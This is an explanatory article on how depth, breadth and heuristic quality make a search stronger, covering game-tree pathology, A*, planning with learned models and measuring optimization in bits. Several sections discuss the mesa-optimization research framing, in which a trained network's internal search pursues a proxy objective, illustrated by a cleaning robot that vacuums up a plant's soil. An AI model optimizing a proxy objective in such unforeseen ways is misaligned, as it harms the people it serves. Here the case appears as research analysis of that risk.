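# Search strength: depth, breadth and heuristic quality, and whether dangerous optimization begins at a threshold

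## What internal search is and what makes it stronger or weaker

In artificial intelligence, search is a method of choosing in which a system generates candidates, such as moves in a game or routes across a city, evaluates each by some standard, and selects the best. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, gave the idea its classic form in the *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They described a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of possible solutions, and solving it as generating something that passes the test. Plenty of good behavior involves no search. For example, a driver who has taken the same road home for ten years turns left at the church without comparing the alternatives.

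Programmers write most searches by hand, but a search can also arise inside an AI system during training. This is called internal search, and it interests AI safety researchers because a system that looks for the best way to reach a goal may find one that nobody foresaw. How likely this is depends partly on search strength, a loose notion that combines depth, breadth and heuristic quality and has no agreed scale.

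### One small tree

Depth is how many steps ahead a search follows the consequences of a candidate. Breadth is how many alternatives it compares at each step. A heuristic is a quick, fallible estimate of how good a candidate or position is. A search uses it to decide where to look and to evaluate the point where it stops.

Suppose an agent makes two moves and then collects a prize. The first move is A, B, C or D, and each can be followed by either of two second moves, so the tree of moves has eight endings.

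| First move | Quick estimate after one move | Prizes at the two endings | A poor heuristic's estimates of those prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 5 and 3 | 5 and 4 |
| B | 6 | 6 and 2 | 6 and 3 |
| C | 4 | 9 and 1 | 4 and 2 |
| D | 3 | 4 and 2 | 3 and 8 |

A search that looks two moves deep along every branch and values the endings correctly finds the prize of 9 and chooses C. A one-step search stops after the first move, where A looks best at 7, so it chooses A and can then collect at most 5. A narrow search looks two moves deep but follows only A and B, the two first moves with the highest quick estimates. It chooses B for a prize of 6 and never examines the endings after C. A search with the poor heuristic examines all eight endings but misjudges them. It chooses D for an ending that it values at 8 and collects 2, which is less than half of what the one-step search can collect, even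 though it examined twice as many positions.

In a game with an opponent, the search has to assume that the opponent will choose the most damaging replies. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a version of four-in-a-row. The program first rates one candidate move at 2.3, the highest rating of any move. It then evaluates three replies by the opponent, finds that the worst of them leaves a position worth only 0.3, and lowers the move's rating to 0.3.

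A search can't increase depth and breadth without limit, because a tree with B options at each of D steps has B to the power D lines. Thirty options and four steps already make 810,000 lines. Chess games last much longer than four moves, so in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) proposed scoring unfinished positions with an approximate formula. He also distinguished programs that examine every move from those that examine only a few plausible ones.

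### From a thermostat to a chess engine

A thermostat could search by predicting the room's temperature a minute after turning the heating up and a minute after turning it down, then picking whichever action brings the room closer to the set point. This search has two candidates and a depth of one step, and its heuristic is the difference between the predicted temperature and the set point. An ordinary thermostat compares no options and follows a fixed rule, turning the heating on below 20 degrees and off above, but someone sitting in the room could not tell the two devices apart.

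The one-move chess player searches just as shallowly but is far stronger. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, built one from a neural network, a large mathematical function made of layers of simple arithmetic. The layers contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are tuned during training until the outputs fit the training examples. The examples here were some 15 billion evaluations of chess moves by Stockfish 16, a leading conventional engine. Given a position and one legal move, the network estimates the chance of winning. A few lines of ordinary code repeat this for every legal move, about thirty on average, and play the move with the highest estimate. The system reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as playing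 without explicit search because it doesn't explore a tree, but it still generates, evaluates and selects moves. It has a depth of one and complete breadth, and nearly all its strength comes from the heuristic.

Some chess engines add tree search to a network that evaluates positions. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the evaluation network of one such engine, Leela Chess Zero, rated 2418 when it picked the best-looking next position without further search. The full engine, which uses another network output to suggest promising moves and runs 400 rounds of tree search before each move, rated 2858. By the usual interpretation of such ratings, the stronger side in a 440-point gap can expect to score about 93 percent of the points. Some of the gap may come from the suggested moves rather than from search depth.

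Human planners search very small trees. Chess programs of the 1970s grew trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters, according to Newell and Simon, seldom explored more than a hundred. Grandmasters searched nearly as deeply as the programs but considered fewer moves at each step, because they knew which ones deserved attention. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence.

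Psychologists have since estimated planning depth, heuristic quality and the rate of oversights separately. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a search program to people's moves in their four-in-a-row game and estimated that players plan four to six moves ahead. The later moves in these plans are only rough, however, and the fitted program often keeps searching after its choice has settled. They defined heuristic quality as the correlation between a player's quick estimates and the objective value of positions. Over five practice sessions, 30 volunteers gained about 90 rating points. In the model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and fewer oversights for 46, while heuristic quality fell slightly. Heuristic quality did improve among 1,000 users of a mobile version, who started with worse heuristics.

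Complete beginners hardly look ahead. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 238 people to judge who would win unfamiliar board games before playing them. A model that searched one step deep with some general-purpose heuristics explained 81 percent of the variation in their answers, while a model that searched about five moves deep with a more refined heuristic explained 65 percent.

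### Search inside a single pass

Leela's tree search sits outside its neural network, in code that programmers wrote and can inspect. It is harder to establish whether a network also searches within its own computation, and the structure of that computation limits what kind of search is possible. A forward pass, which is one run of a network from input to output, takes a fixed number of sequential steps. The version of Leela's network that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* has 15 layers. Information moves through them in one direction only, so a forward pass cannot loop, whereas a hand-written search can keep looping for as long as it is allowed to run. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the research company Conjecture, points out that a layer in a transformer, the type of network behind most current AI, cannot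 pass information back to itself, so a transformer that needs to evaluate positions several times in one pass has to learn the evaluation routine several times over, in different layers.

A network could also use look-ahead, which is weaker than search. Look-ahead means using representations of future steps to choose the present one, and it requires following only one line of steps. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela's network but said they had not tested whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, later reported evidence that the network does consider alternatives.

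### The 2019 definition and the worry behind it

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" of possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Producing good results is not enough. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because it runs no algorithm and its designer did the searching. By the same reasoning, the thermostat with a fixed rule is not an optimizer, but the one that compares two predictions arguably is.

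Training is an optimizer too, since it searches possible parameter settings for ones that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimizer, "mesa" being their opposite of "meta". No programmer wrote this network's objective, which they call the mesa-objective. Training keeps whatever scores well, and that may be a network that optimizes a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. Their example is a cleaning robot whose internal objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to clean the floor, so the robot does well. Later it comes across a potted plant and vacuums up the soil.

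"Risks from Learned Optimization" raises two worries about networks that run an internal search. A network might turn out to be a powerful optimizer when nobody intended to build one, and take extreme actions outside its intended job. Or its designers might accept that it optimizes but find that it optimizes for the wrong thing.

Evan Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP why the definition concerns internals rather than behavior. Suppose developers train a model on small mazes with a green arrow at each exit. The model may learn to reach the exit or to reach the arrow, and nobody can tell which during training because both goals lead to the same moves. In larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle, the two goals lead to different moves. A model that only follows rules of thumb could make the same moves in training as a model with either goal, then fail in the larger mazes in a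 different way from both.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of why training would produce search. Suppose training supplies P bits of optimization, each of which halves the remaining options, and spreads them over N situations that each require different behavior. A network that does not search gets P/N bits of tuning for each situation. Alternatively, training can use f(x) bits to produce a network that applies x bits of its own search in every situation, and each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. Search gives more optimization per situation when x is larger than f(x)/N. For example, let P be 1,000 and let it take 100 bits to produce a network capable of 10 bits of search. With two situations, each gets 460 bits with search and 500 without. With ten situations the two are equal, and with a hundred, each gets 19 bits with search and 10 without. The model rests on assumptions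 that Hubinger and colleagues call questionable, among them that the number of bits needed to produce a searching network does not depend on how varied the world is, but it shows why they expected varied tasks to favor search.

The risk also depends on how strong the search is. The dust-collecting robot is harmless while it compares only ways of vacuuming the floor. To go wrong, it has to consider the plant's soil as a source of dust and estimate well enough how much dust the soil would yield. Hubinger and colleagues describe a case like this, in which a simple strategy happens to suit the designers but a more complicated one does not. The system behaves well until it has run long enough to find the complicated strategy.

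Yet their definition classes a system as either an optimizer or not, while depth, breadth and heuristic quality all vary by degree. Hubinger himself spoke in degrees when he discussed actual cases. He thought people count as mesa-optimizers, though not as central examples, since comparing many options before every small action would take far too much effort. He guessed that OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics, with perhaps a little search. The 2019 paper acknowledges that there is no general and precise definition of "optimizer", and leaves open whether search is necessary or sufficient for the coherent but unsafe objectives it warns about. Others have since disputed the definition more broadly.

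This raises two questions. The first is how to measure the strength of a search. Counting the positions examined isn't enough, because that would rank the misjudging search in the small tree above the one-step search that beat it. The second is whether danger begins at a particular amount of search, perhaps as soon as a network searches at all, or rises gradually as search gets stronger, at a rate that depends on how far the objective is from what people want.

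## How depth, breadth and heuristic quality trade off in search algorithms

Every search has a limited amount of computation to divide among depth, breadth and the heuristic, since a more careful estimate takes longer to compute. Suppose a planner has 30 options at each of 8 steps, roughly the position of a chess player looking four moves ahead for each side. There are 30 to the power 8 possible plans, or about 6.6 × 10^11, and a computer that checked a million plans a second would need seven and a half days to check them all. Because depth is the exponent, a ninth step would increase that time to more than seven months, whereas a 31st option at every step would add only about 30 percent.

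Faster methods examine only some of these plans. A common way to compare them is by effective branching factor, the number of options per step that would make an exhaustive search of the same depth examine the same number of endings. If a method examines N endings at depth D, its effective branching factor is the D-th root of N. Small reductions in this number save a lot of work. Halving it from 30 to 15 cuts the number of endings examined in an eight-step search by a factor of 256.

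### Skipping lines that cannot matter

In a two-player game, much of the tree doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a program has established that move A guarantees it a position worth 5. It then finds that the opponent can answer move B with a reply that leaves it with only 3. Move B is therefore worth at most 3, so the program can drop it without examining the opponent's other replies. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree and gives the same value as searching every line.

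*Learning to Play* (2026) uses two smaller trees inside the full one to derive a limit on how much alpha-beta can skip. To prove that a position is worth at least a certain amount, a program needs only one good move of its own at each turn, but it has to check every reply. To prove that the position is worth no more than that, it has to check all its own moves but needs only one good reply to each. In the eight-step example, each proof covers 30⁴, or 810,000, endings, and the two proofs share one ending. Alpha-beta therefore has to examine at least 1,619,999 of the 656 billion endings. This minimum gives an effective branching factor of about 6, which falls towards the square root of 30, about 5.5, as the search gets deeper.

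Alpha-beta reaches this minimum only if it tries the best moves first. *Heuristic Search Theory* (Pearl, 1981), a survey of the field's mathematical results, notes that it may have to examine every ending if it tries them in the worst order. For moves in random order, Pearl's formula gives an effective branching factor of about 11.4 when there are 30 options. Programs therefore use a heuristic to sort the moves before searching them. Perfect sorting lets a program search about twice as deep as an exhaustive search on a similar budget, so a better heuristic can increase depth. A cleverer algorithm does not necessarily lower the branching factor further. A rival method, SSS*, examines fewer positions than alpha-beta, but Pearl reported that its effective branching factor is the same.

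### Dropping lines that look bad

A planner without an opponent can't use alpha-beta pruning, which stops examining replies to a move once one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative. The planner can instead keep only the options that look most promising, which can save far more computation than alpha-beta but may discard the best plan.

If the planner in the example keeps the 3 most promising of its 30 options at each step, 6,561 plans remain, one for every hundred million it started with. Choosing which options to keep takes 98,400 quick estimates, which is still very little computation. If the heuristic keeps the right option 95 percent of the time, the chance that the search keeps the best plan through all eight steps is 0.95 to the power 8, or 0.66. If it keeps the right option 99 percent of the time, the chance is 0.92. Improving the heuristic by four percentage points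 at each step therefore cuts the risk of losing the best plan from about one in three to one in thirteen.

A deeper search needs a better heuristic. A heuristic that is right 95 percent of the time at each step preserves the best plan 66 percent of the time over eight steps, but only 44 percent of the time over 16. Getting 66 percent over 16 steps takes a heuristic that is right about 97.5 percent of the time. Extra breadth can make up for a weak heuristic, since the right option is more likely to be among the top five than among the top three, but keeping five options at each of eight steps leaves 390,625 plans, about sixty times as many as keeping three.

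This arithmetic assumes that the heuristic's mistakes are independent, which they often aren't. A chess heuristic that counts pieces will undervalue nearly every sacrifice, so it may almost always keep the best plan in quiet positions but almost never when that plan begins by giving up a queen. Losing the best plan also matters less when the second-best is nearly as good.

Beam search is stricter because it keeps a fixed number of partial plans in total, however deep it goes. With a beam of three, it rates the 30 possible first steps and keeps the best 3, then rates the 90 ways of extending those and again keeps the best 3, and so on. After eight steps it has rated only 660 partial plans, and each further step adds 90, so the number rated grows in proportion to depth instead of exponentially. But at each step, a plan is now ranked against the extensions of every other plan that was kept.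 With the same heuristic, beam search keeps the best plan no more often than a planner that keeps three options at every position, and it may keep it much less often.

### Nearly perfect heuristics

A*, a standard method for finding shortest routes, uses a heuristic to guide its search but is still guaranteed to find the best answer. For each partial route, it adds the distance covered so far to an estimate of the distance remaining, then extends the route with the lowest total. Suppose a driver has covered 40 kilometers and the destination is 60 kilometers away in a straight line. The road can't be shorter than the straight line, so the whole trip must be at least 100 kilometers. Once A* has found a complete route of 95 kilometers, it can discard this one.

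A* goes straight to the goal with a perfect heuristic, but with no heuristic it has to search everything nearer than the goal, and the number of nodes it searches grows exponentially with distance. Pearl collected results on heuristics between these extremes, for a tree with a single goal and a heuristic that never overestimates. The number of nodes searched grows only in proportion to the distance if the error stays below a fixed number of steps however far away the goal is, but it grows exponentially if the error grows in proportion to the distance. This holds on average as well as in the worst case, and a small share of bad estimates is enough. In a tree with 30 branches at each point, for example, growth is exponential if every estimate has more than a 1 in 30 chance of being off by more than some fixed percentage. Growth stays polynomial, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the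 distance, only if typical errors grow no faster than the logarithm of the distance.

Helmert and Röger (2008) showed in *How Good is Almost Perfect?* that even an almost perfect heuristic doesn't prevent exponential growth in search on many standard planning problems, although these results suggest that a good enough heuristic would. They gave A* an imaginary heuristic equal to the exact number of steps remaining minus a small constant, such as 1, then counted the states that A* would still have to examine.

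In Gripper, one of their problems, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan takes 47 steps. If the heuristic is off by one step, A* has to examine at least 5,046,269 states, about half of those the robot can reach. If it is off by three, A* has to examine all but 34 of about ten million, so the heuristic is almost useless. Each additional ball more than doubles the number of reachable states. In another problem, a robot arm has to move one block from the top of a tower to the bottom. With 15 blocks and an error of one step, A* has to examine more than 103 million states.

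The earlier results assumed that there is only one goal and that no two routes lead to the same state. In Gripper, the order in which the robot carries the balls doesn't matter, so a huge number of states lie on some shortest plan. A heuristic that is one step too optimistic can't rule any of them out, since each seems to offer a chance of finishing one step sooner.

The hard part is proving that no shorter plan exists. Helmert and Röger reported that two leading planners of the time, which had to find the shortest plan, could solve at most 8 of 20 standard Gripper tasks, while planners that accepted any workable plan solved all 20 in a few milliseconds. Gripper itself is not hard, since a program that treats the balls as interchangeable can find the shortest plan in polynomial time. The result concerns A* and similar methods, and it means that past a certain point, describing the problem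 better or accepting a good plan that may not be the shortest can save more work than improving the heuristic.

### When deeper search chooses worse

Extra search takes time. Around 1980, researchers found that it can also make decisions worse, even when computing time is unlimited.

In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studied an infinite family of idealized games. A program searches to a fixed depth, estimates the positions there with an error-prone heuristic, and works backwards, assuming that each side picks the move with the best estimate for itself. Nau proved that for almost every heuristic of the kind he modeled, and for all but finitely many of these games, the program's choices become closer to random as it searches deeper. This happens because repeatedly taking the highest and lowest estimates eventually gives every move the same value. The effect, which became known as game-tree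 pathology, is avoided only when the search reaches the end of the game.

A calculation in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) helps explain where the errors come from. Suppose a heuristic mistakes a won position for a lost one, or the reverse, 10 percent of the time. If a player has two moves and both lose, a search one step ahead recognizes that the position is lost only if it judges both moves correctly. It is wrong 19 percent of the time, almost twice as often as the heuristic applied directly to the position. When both moves win, the same search is wrong only 1 percent of the time, because both estimates have to be wrong. Zuckerman and colleagues concluded that any game that either player could win should contain some positions where searching deeper does harm.

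*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) found the effect in a game that Judea Pearl had invented for another purpose. The board is a grid of squares, each marked 1 or 0 at random. Two players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, one cutting vertically and the other horizontally, until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. The heuristic counts the 1s still on the board, which is a sensible guide and becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks.

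Nau then changed only the way the board is filled. Each branch of the game tree now adds or subtracts a point at random, and a final square is a 1 if the points along the path to it total more than zero. Neighboring positions share most of their path, so they tend to be similarly good or bad. The table gives the chance of choosing correctly 14 moves from the end, when one of the two moves wins and the other loses. Choosing at random would give 0.50.

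| Search depth | Squares filled independently | Neighboring positions related |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With independent squares, searching eleven steps deeper removes the heuristic's small advantage. One more step makes the choice perfect, because the search can then identify the winning move with certainty. Every increase in depth in the table helps when the positions are related.

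Chess resembles the second game more than the first, since one move seldom changes everything about a position. Chess programs had been improving for years by searching deeper. Nau noted that the most successful ones searched deeper even when that meant using a faster, less accurate heuristic.

Pearl traced the problem to programs treating each estimate as if it were the true value. Suppose move A lets the opponent choose between two positions, each with a 50 percent chance of being a forced win for the player. With move B, the chances are 40 and 90 percent. The usual method compares the worst cases, 50 and 40, and picks A. But against a perfect opponent, the player needs both positions to be winnable. If the chances are independent, the probability of that is 25 percent for A and 36 percent for B, so B is better.

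Pearl suggested that real games mostly escape this problem because real opponents are not perfect. An opponent who shares the program's estimates will choose the position that looks worst for the program, as the usual method assumes. He also thought that heuristics might become accurate enough near the end of a game to outweigh the added errors, though Nau's experiment shows that improving accuracy is not always sufficient. Zuckerman and colleagues review another of Pearl's explanations, that real games contain traps, which are moves that end the game abruptly. A deeper search finds more of these early endings and can score them with near certainty instead of guessing.

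An experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 1985) supports the idea about traps. A game-playing program played worse with deeper search when its heuristic recognized wins only at the very bottom of the tree. This pathology disappeared when the heuristic recognized wins at various levels.

*Pathology in heuristic search* (Luštrek, 2008) offers a different explanation for why deeper search helps, one that requires neither traps nor any special similarity between neighboring positions. Luštrek replaced the labels "won" and "lost" with a continuous scale and added random error to the heuristic's estimates on that scale. Because each move changes a position's value by only a limited amount, positions near an undecided starting point are also nearly undecided, while positions further down the tree can be clearly won or lost. A moderate error rarely makes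 a clearly won position look lost, so the heuristic makes fewer serious mistakes at greater depth. In Luštrek's model this was enough to make deeper search beneficial. The pathology returned when he allowed only a few possible values, and it was more likely when there were more options per move.

Pathology occurs in real games as well as invented ones. By Zuckerman and colleagues' account, *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) found it in 5.5 to 9.2 percent of positions in chess endgames, although deeper search helped in these endgames overall. In the African board game Kalah, deeper search did harm throughout the game when players had enough options per move. The effect also appeared in 19.7 percent of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. *Thinking Too Much* (Luštrek and Bulitko, 2008) found it common when programs look for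 paths across maps from commercial computer games, though Luštrek described the effect there as not very strong.

A program can avoid some of the harm from searching deeper by estimating its own error. Zuckerman and colleagues built a version of game-tree search that passes an error estimate up the tree with each value and stops early where searching further would increase the error. It chose correctly more often than the standard method, and in one version of Kalah it played better at every depth they tested.

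### Planning with an inaccurate model

Most board games have known rules, so a program can work out exactly which position follows a move. A robot or a trading program has to predict the results of its actions, and its predictions can be wrong. If a model predicts each step correctly 95 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets eight steps in a row right only 66 percent of the time.

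In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza and colleagues (2015) identified another reason to plan less far ahead. They studied an agent that learns from limited data how its actions change the world, then computes the best policy for its learned model. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. The agent's planning horizon depends on a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps, and a factor of 0.99 gives about 100.

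Jiang and colleagues proved an upper limit on how much an agent can lose by planning with a learned model. Part of the limit comes from ignoring distant rewards, and this part shrinks as the planning horizon gets longer. The rest comes from errors in the model, and it grows with the horizon but shrinks as the agent collects more data. The best horizon balances the two, so it can be shorter than the period over which the agent's rewards count.

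The second part grows because a longer horizon gives the agent more ways to be misled. An agent that cares only about its next reward, and knows the reward for each action, has the same best policy whatever it believes about later consequences. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could be best under some model of the world, and the agent can overfit, choosing a bad policy because a chance pattern in the data makes it look good. In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found that agents with little data did best with short horizons, and that the best horizon grew with the amount of data.

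Search can overfit in other settings too. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that sorts cases into categories, and programs usually build one by choosing the best next question without looking ahead. In an example in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), looking ahead raised accuracy on the training data from 85 to 90 percent. But the paper reports that looking ahead often helps only marginally on new cases and sometimes produces a less accurate tree.

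### Why searchers have no single ranking

One searcher is at least as strong as another if it chooses at least as well on every problem. This definition ranks only some pairs. If two searchers evaluate plans perfectly, and the first considers every plan the second does and more, the first can't do worse. Pearl noted that one heuristic for A* is also the better choice over another if it never overestimates and is more accurate at every point. But if each heuristic is more accurate in some places, neither is better in general.

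When one searcher is deeper and the other broader, neither is simply stronger. A search of all 30 options to a depth of 4 steps examines 810,000 endings. With a smaller budget of 531,441 endings, a search that keeps 3 options at each position can go 12 steps deep. In a chess position where a queen sacrifice wins within four steps, the broad search will find it, but the deep search will probably discard the sacrifice because it looks terrible. If a series of natural-looking moves wins on the eleventh step instead, the deep search can find the win, which is beyond the broad search's depth.

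Even when two searches differ only in depth, the advantage of the deeper one depends on the problem, and a single extra step can produce it. *Depth or Description?* (2026) describes a task in which an agent pays for pieces of information before it acts. One piece reveals which group of k others will be useful, so the full sequence takes k + 1 purchases. A search k steps deep cannot calculate the value of the full sequence, but a search one step deeper can. In tests where the agent learned its model from data, that extra step raised the average score by 0.44 on a scale with a maximum of 1. The task was designed to reward planning, and the experiment does not show how common such cases are in practice.

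A searcher with more depth, more breadth and a heuristic that is more accurate on average can still make a worse choice in a pathological position, or when its model of the world is wrong. A searcher with very little depth can also be very strong, like the chess player built by Ruoss and colleagues, which looks only one move ahead. A limit on depth alone would therefore allow that player but block a much deeper search that is harmless because its heuristic is poor.

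## Measuring search power in bits

Depth, breadth and heuristic quality describe how a search works. Another way to compare searches is to ignore how they work and ask how unlikely it is that chance would have done as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed this in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best. It also needs a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimization took place. Then:

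optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

Search power can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the probability that chance would do at least as well as the agent. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes and an agent gets the second best. Chance would do at least that well two times in eight, or one in four, which is two halvings, so the agent scores 2 bits. The best outcome scores 3 bits and the worst scores 0. An outcome that chance would match or beat one time in a million scores about 19.9 bits.

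The small tree in the first section also has eight endings, with prizes of 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1. If all eight are equally likely by default, the full two-step search scores 3 bits for its prize of 9, the narrow search scores 2 bits for its 6, and the one-step search scores 1.4 bits for its 5. The search with the poor heuristic scores only 0.2 bits, because seven of the eight endings are at least as good as the one it picks. Yudkowsky's measure therefore ranks that search last, although it tied for first in the number of positions examined.

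### Three counts for one search

Best-of-n, about the simplest kind of search, draws n candidates at random and keeps the one that scores highest. Developers use it with language models by generating n answers to the same question and having a scoring program pick the highest-scoring one. The default distribution is then the model's usual behavior. Researchers count the bits in even this search in at least three ways, which give different results for n = 1,000 with no ties.

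| What is counted | Formula | Best of 1,000 | One random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halvings from n candidates to one | log₂ n | 9.97 bits | 0 bits |
| Average score on Yudkowsky's measure | Hₙ / ln 2 | 10.8 bits | 1.44 bits |
| KL divergence from the default | (ln n − (n − 1)/n) / ln 2 | 8.5 bits | 0 bits |

In the second row, Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is about 7.49 for n = 1,000. It appears because the score of one random draw, before conversion to bits, follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the largest of n such scores averages Hₙ. A single random draw therefore averages 1.44 bits without any optimization. Half of all draws land in the top half of the ranking and score at least one bit, and no draw can score below zero. A score of 2 or 3 bits from one attempt is therefore weak evidence of search.

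KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a search, it is the average of log₂(p/q) over the outputs the search produces, where p is an output's probability with the search and q is its probability without it. Best-of-1,000 makes the very best outputs 1,000 times as likely, an increase of 9.97 bits. The typical selected output is not quite that good, so its probability rises by less, and the average is about 1.44 bits lower.

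The formula in the third row was the standard one for language models for years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper limit. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, one of them better. Drawing more samples can at most make the better answer certain, which is a divergence of 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.5 bits for n = 1,000. The error is small when repeated answers are unlikely. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats, so for n = 1,000 the formula is nearly exact once every answer has a probability far below one in a million. Long texts usually meet that condition, but yes-or-no answers don't. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as an upper limit.

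The choice of count matters when setting a limit on optimization. A 10-bit limit would permit 1,024 candidates on the first count, about 575 on the second and about 2,780 on the third.

### Where the bits come from

The planner with 30 options at each of 8 steps chooses among 30⁸ plans, so finding the best one takes 39.3 bits of optimization. It first uses quick estimates to keep the 3 most promising options at each step. This cuts the options tenfold eight times, which accounts for 26.6 bits, or about two thirds of the total. Comparing the remaining 6,561 complete plans accounts for the other 12.7 bits.

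This division assumes that the heuristic keeps the best plan. Discarding options adds no bits by itself. If the planner kept 3 random options at each step, it would still discard a hundred million plans for every one it kept, but it would find only the best of 6,561 arbitrary plans, which is worth about 12.7 bits if the plans' values are unrelated.

Comparing more candidates is an inefficient way to gain bits, because each additional bit doubles the number of candidates needed. *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (Wentworth, 2021) applies this to hiring. An employer who tested everyone on Earth would get only about 34 bits of selection, which would soon be used up if the job needed several rare skills at once. Replacing the planner's 26.6 bits of pruning with blind comparison would take a hundred million times as many comparisons. A good heuristic avoids those extra comparisons, but some earlier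 process had to produce it.

### Bits from training and bits from search

Yudkowsky made a similar point about Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Its programmers optimized it once, while the machine had to optimize its play afresh in each game. In a trained network, the corresponding division is between training and run time. In the model by Hubinger and colleagues from the first section, P bits of training and x bits of the network's own search give each of N situations

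(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, where f(x) is the part of P that goes into making the network able to search. The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest. Hubinger and colleagues leave f unspecified. For illustration, let f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search costs more than the one before, and let P be 10,000. One more bit of search then costs about 2x bits of training, or 2x/N per situation, and is worth adding as long as that is less than 1. The best x is therefore N/2, provided that training can afford it.

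| Situations (N) | Bits of search (x) | Training bits spent on search | Tuning bits per situation | Total per situation | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |

With 20 situations, search supplies only 2 percent of the total, and a network without search would do almost as well. With 200 situations, training devotes the whole budget to search, and the total doubles. With more than 200, the budget limits search to 100 bits no matter how varied the world becomes.

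In this version, search grows smoothly as tasks become more varied, but a small change to f produces a jump. Suppose a network needs 900 bits of machinery before it can search at all, so that f(x) = 900 + x² for any x above zero. With fewer than 60 situations, the best network does no search. Just above 60, it does about 30 bits. Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to expect such a requirement, which is that much of a search algorithm may have to be in place before any of it improves performance. They also note that gradual training might then fail to find the searching network even where it would be best. The model is therefore compatible with a threshold at which search appears, but it does not predict one, and it does not cover whether the search would be dangerous.

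The model has limitations, some of which the 2019 paper points out. The number of situations depends on how finely one divides the world, and the computation available at run time limits x even if training would favor a larger value. The formula also adds tuning bits to search bits as if they never overlapped. If tuning has already made a network avoid bad moves, a search that rules out the same moves adds nothing.

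### Dependence on the default

The most common objection to measuring optimization in bits is that the result depends on the default distribution. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. If the default chance were, say, 1 in 2 in Berkeley and 1 in 1,024 in the desert, getting a taco would count as 1 bit of optimization in Berkeley and 10 bits in the desert. The commenter argued that working out the right default is the entire problem, since it amounts to already knowing which tasks are hard. Another commenter objected that the measure makes optimization depend on the observer's knowledge. Someone who knows exactly what a program will do is never surprised by the result, so for that person the program seems not to be optimizing.

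The reply in the same discussion was that Yudkowsky meant the number to be relative. It measures how surprising the result would be to someone who believed no optimizer was present. A person who knows the program well can still work out the same number, even though the result no longer surprises them.

This answers the complaint about knowledge better than the one about tacos. For an agent acting in the world, the default is a world where the agent is absent or does nothing, and people can reasonably disagree about what that world would be like. For best-of-n, anyone can observe the default by sampling the model without the selection step. Bits are most reliable for comparisons that hold one default fixed, such as a model with and without search on the same questions, and least reliable for comparisons between systems as different as a chess engine and a corporation.

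### Silence on resources

Yudkowsky's formula contains no term for time, computing power or effort. Commenters on *How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) objected that exhaustive search would therefore get the highest possible score, although it is about the least intelligent method. One of them compared subtraction with finding values that make a logical formula true, a problem with no known polynomial-time solution. It is easy to choose cases in which a random guess has the same chance of success at both tasks, and a pocket calculator doing the subtraction would then score as high as a machine that could solve the logic problem.

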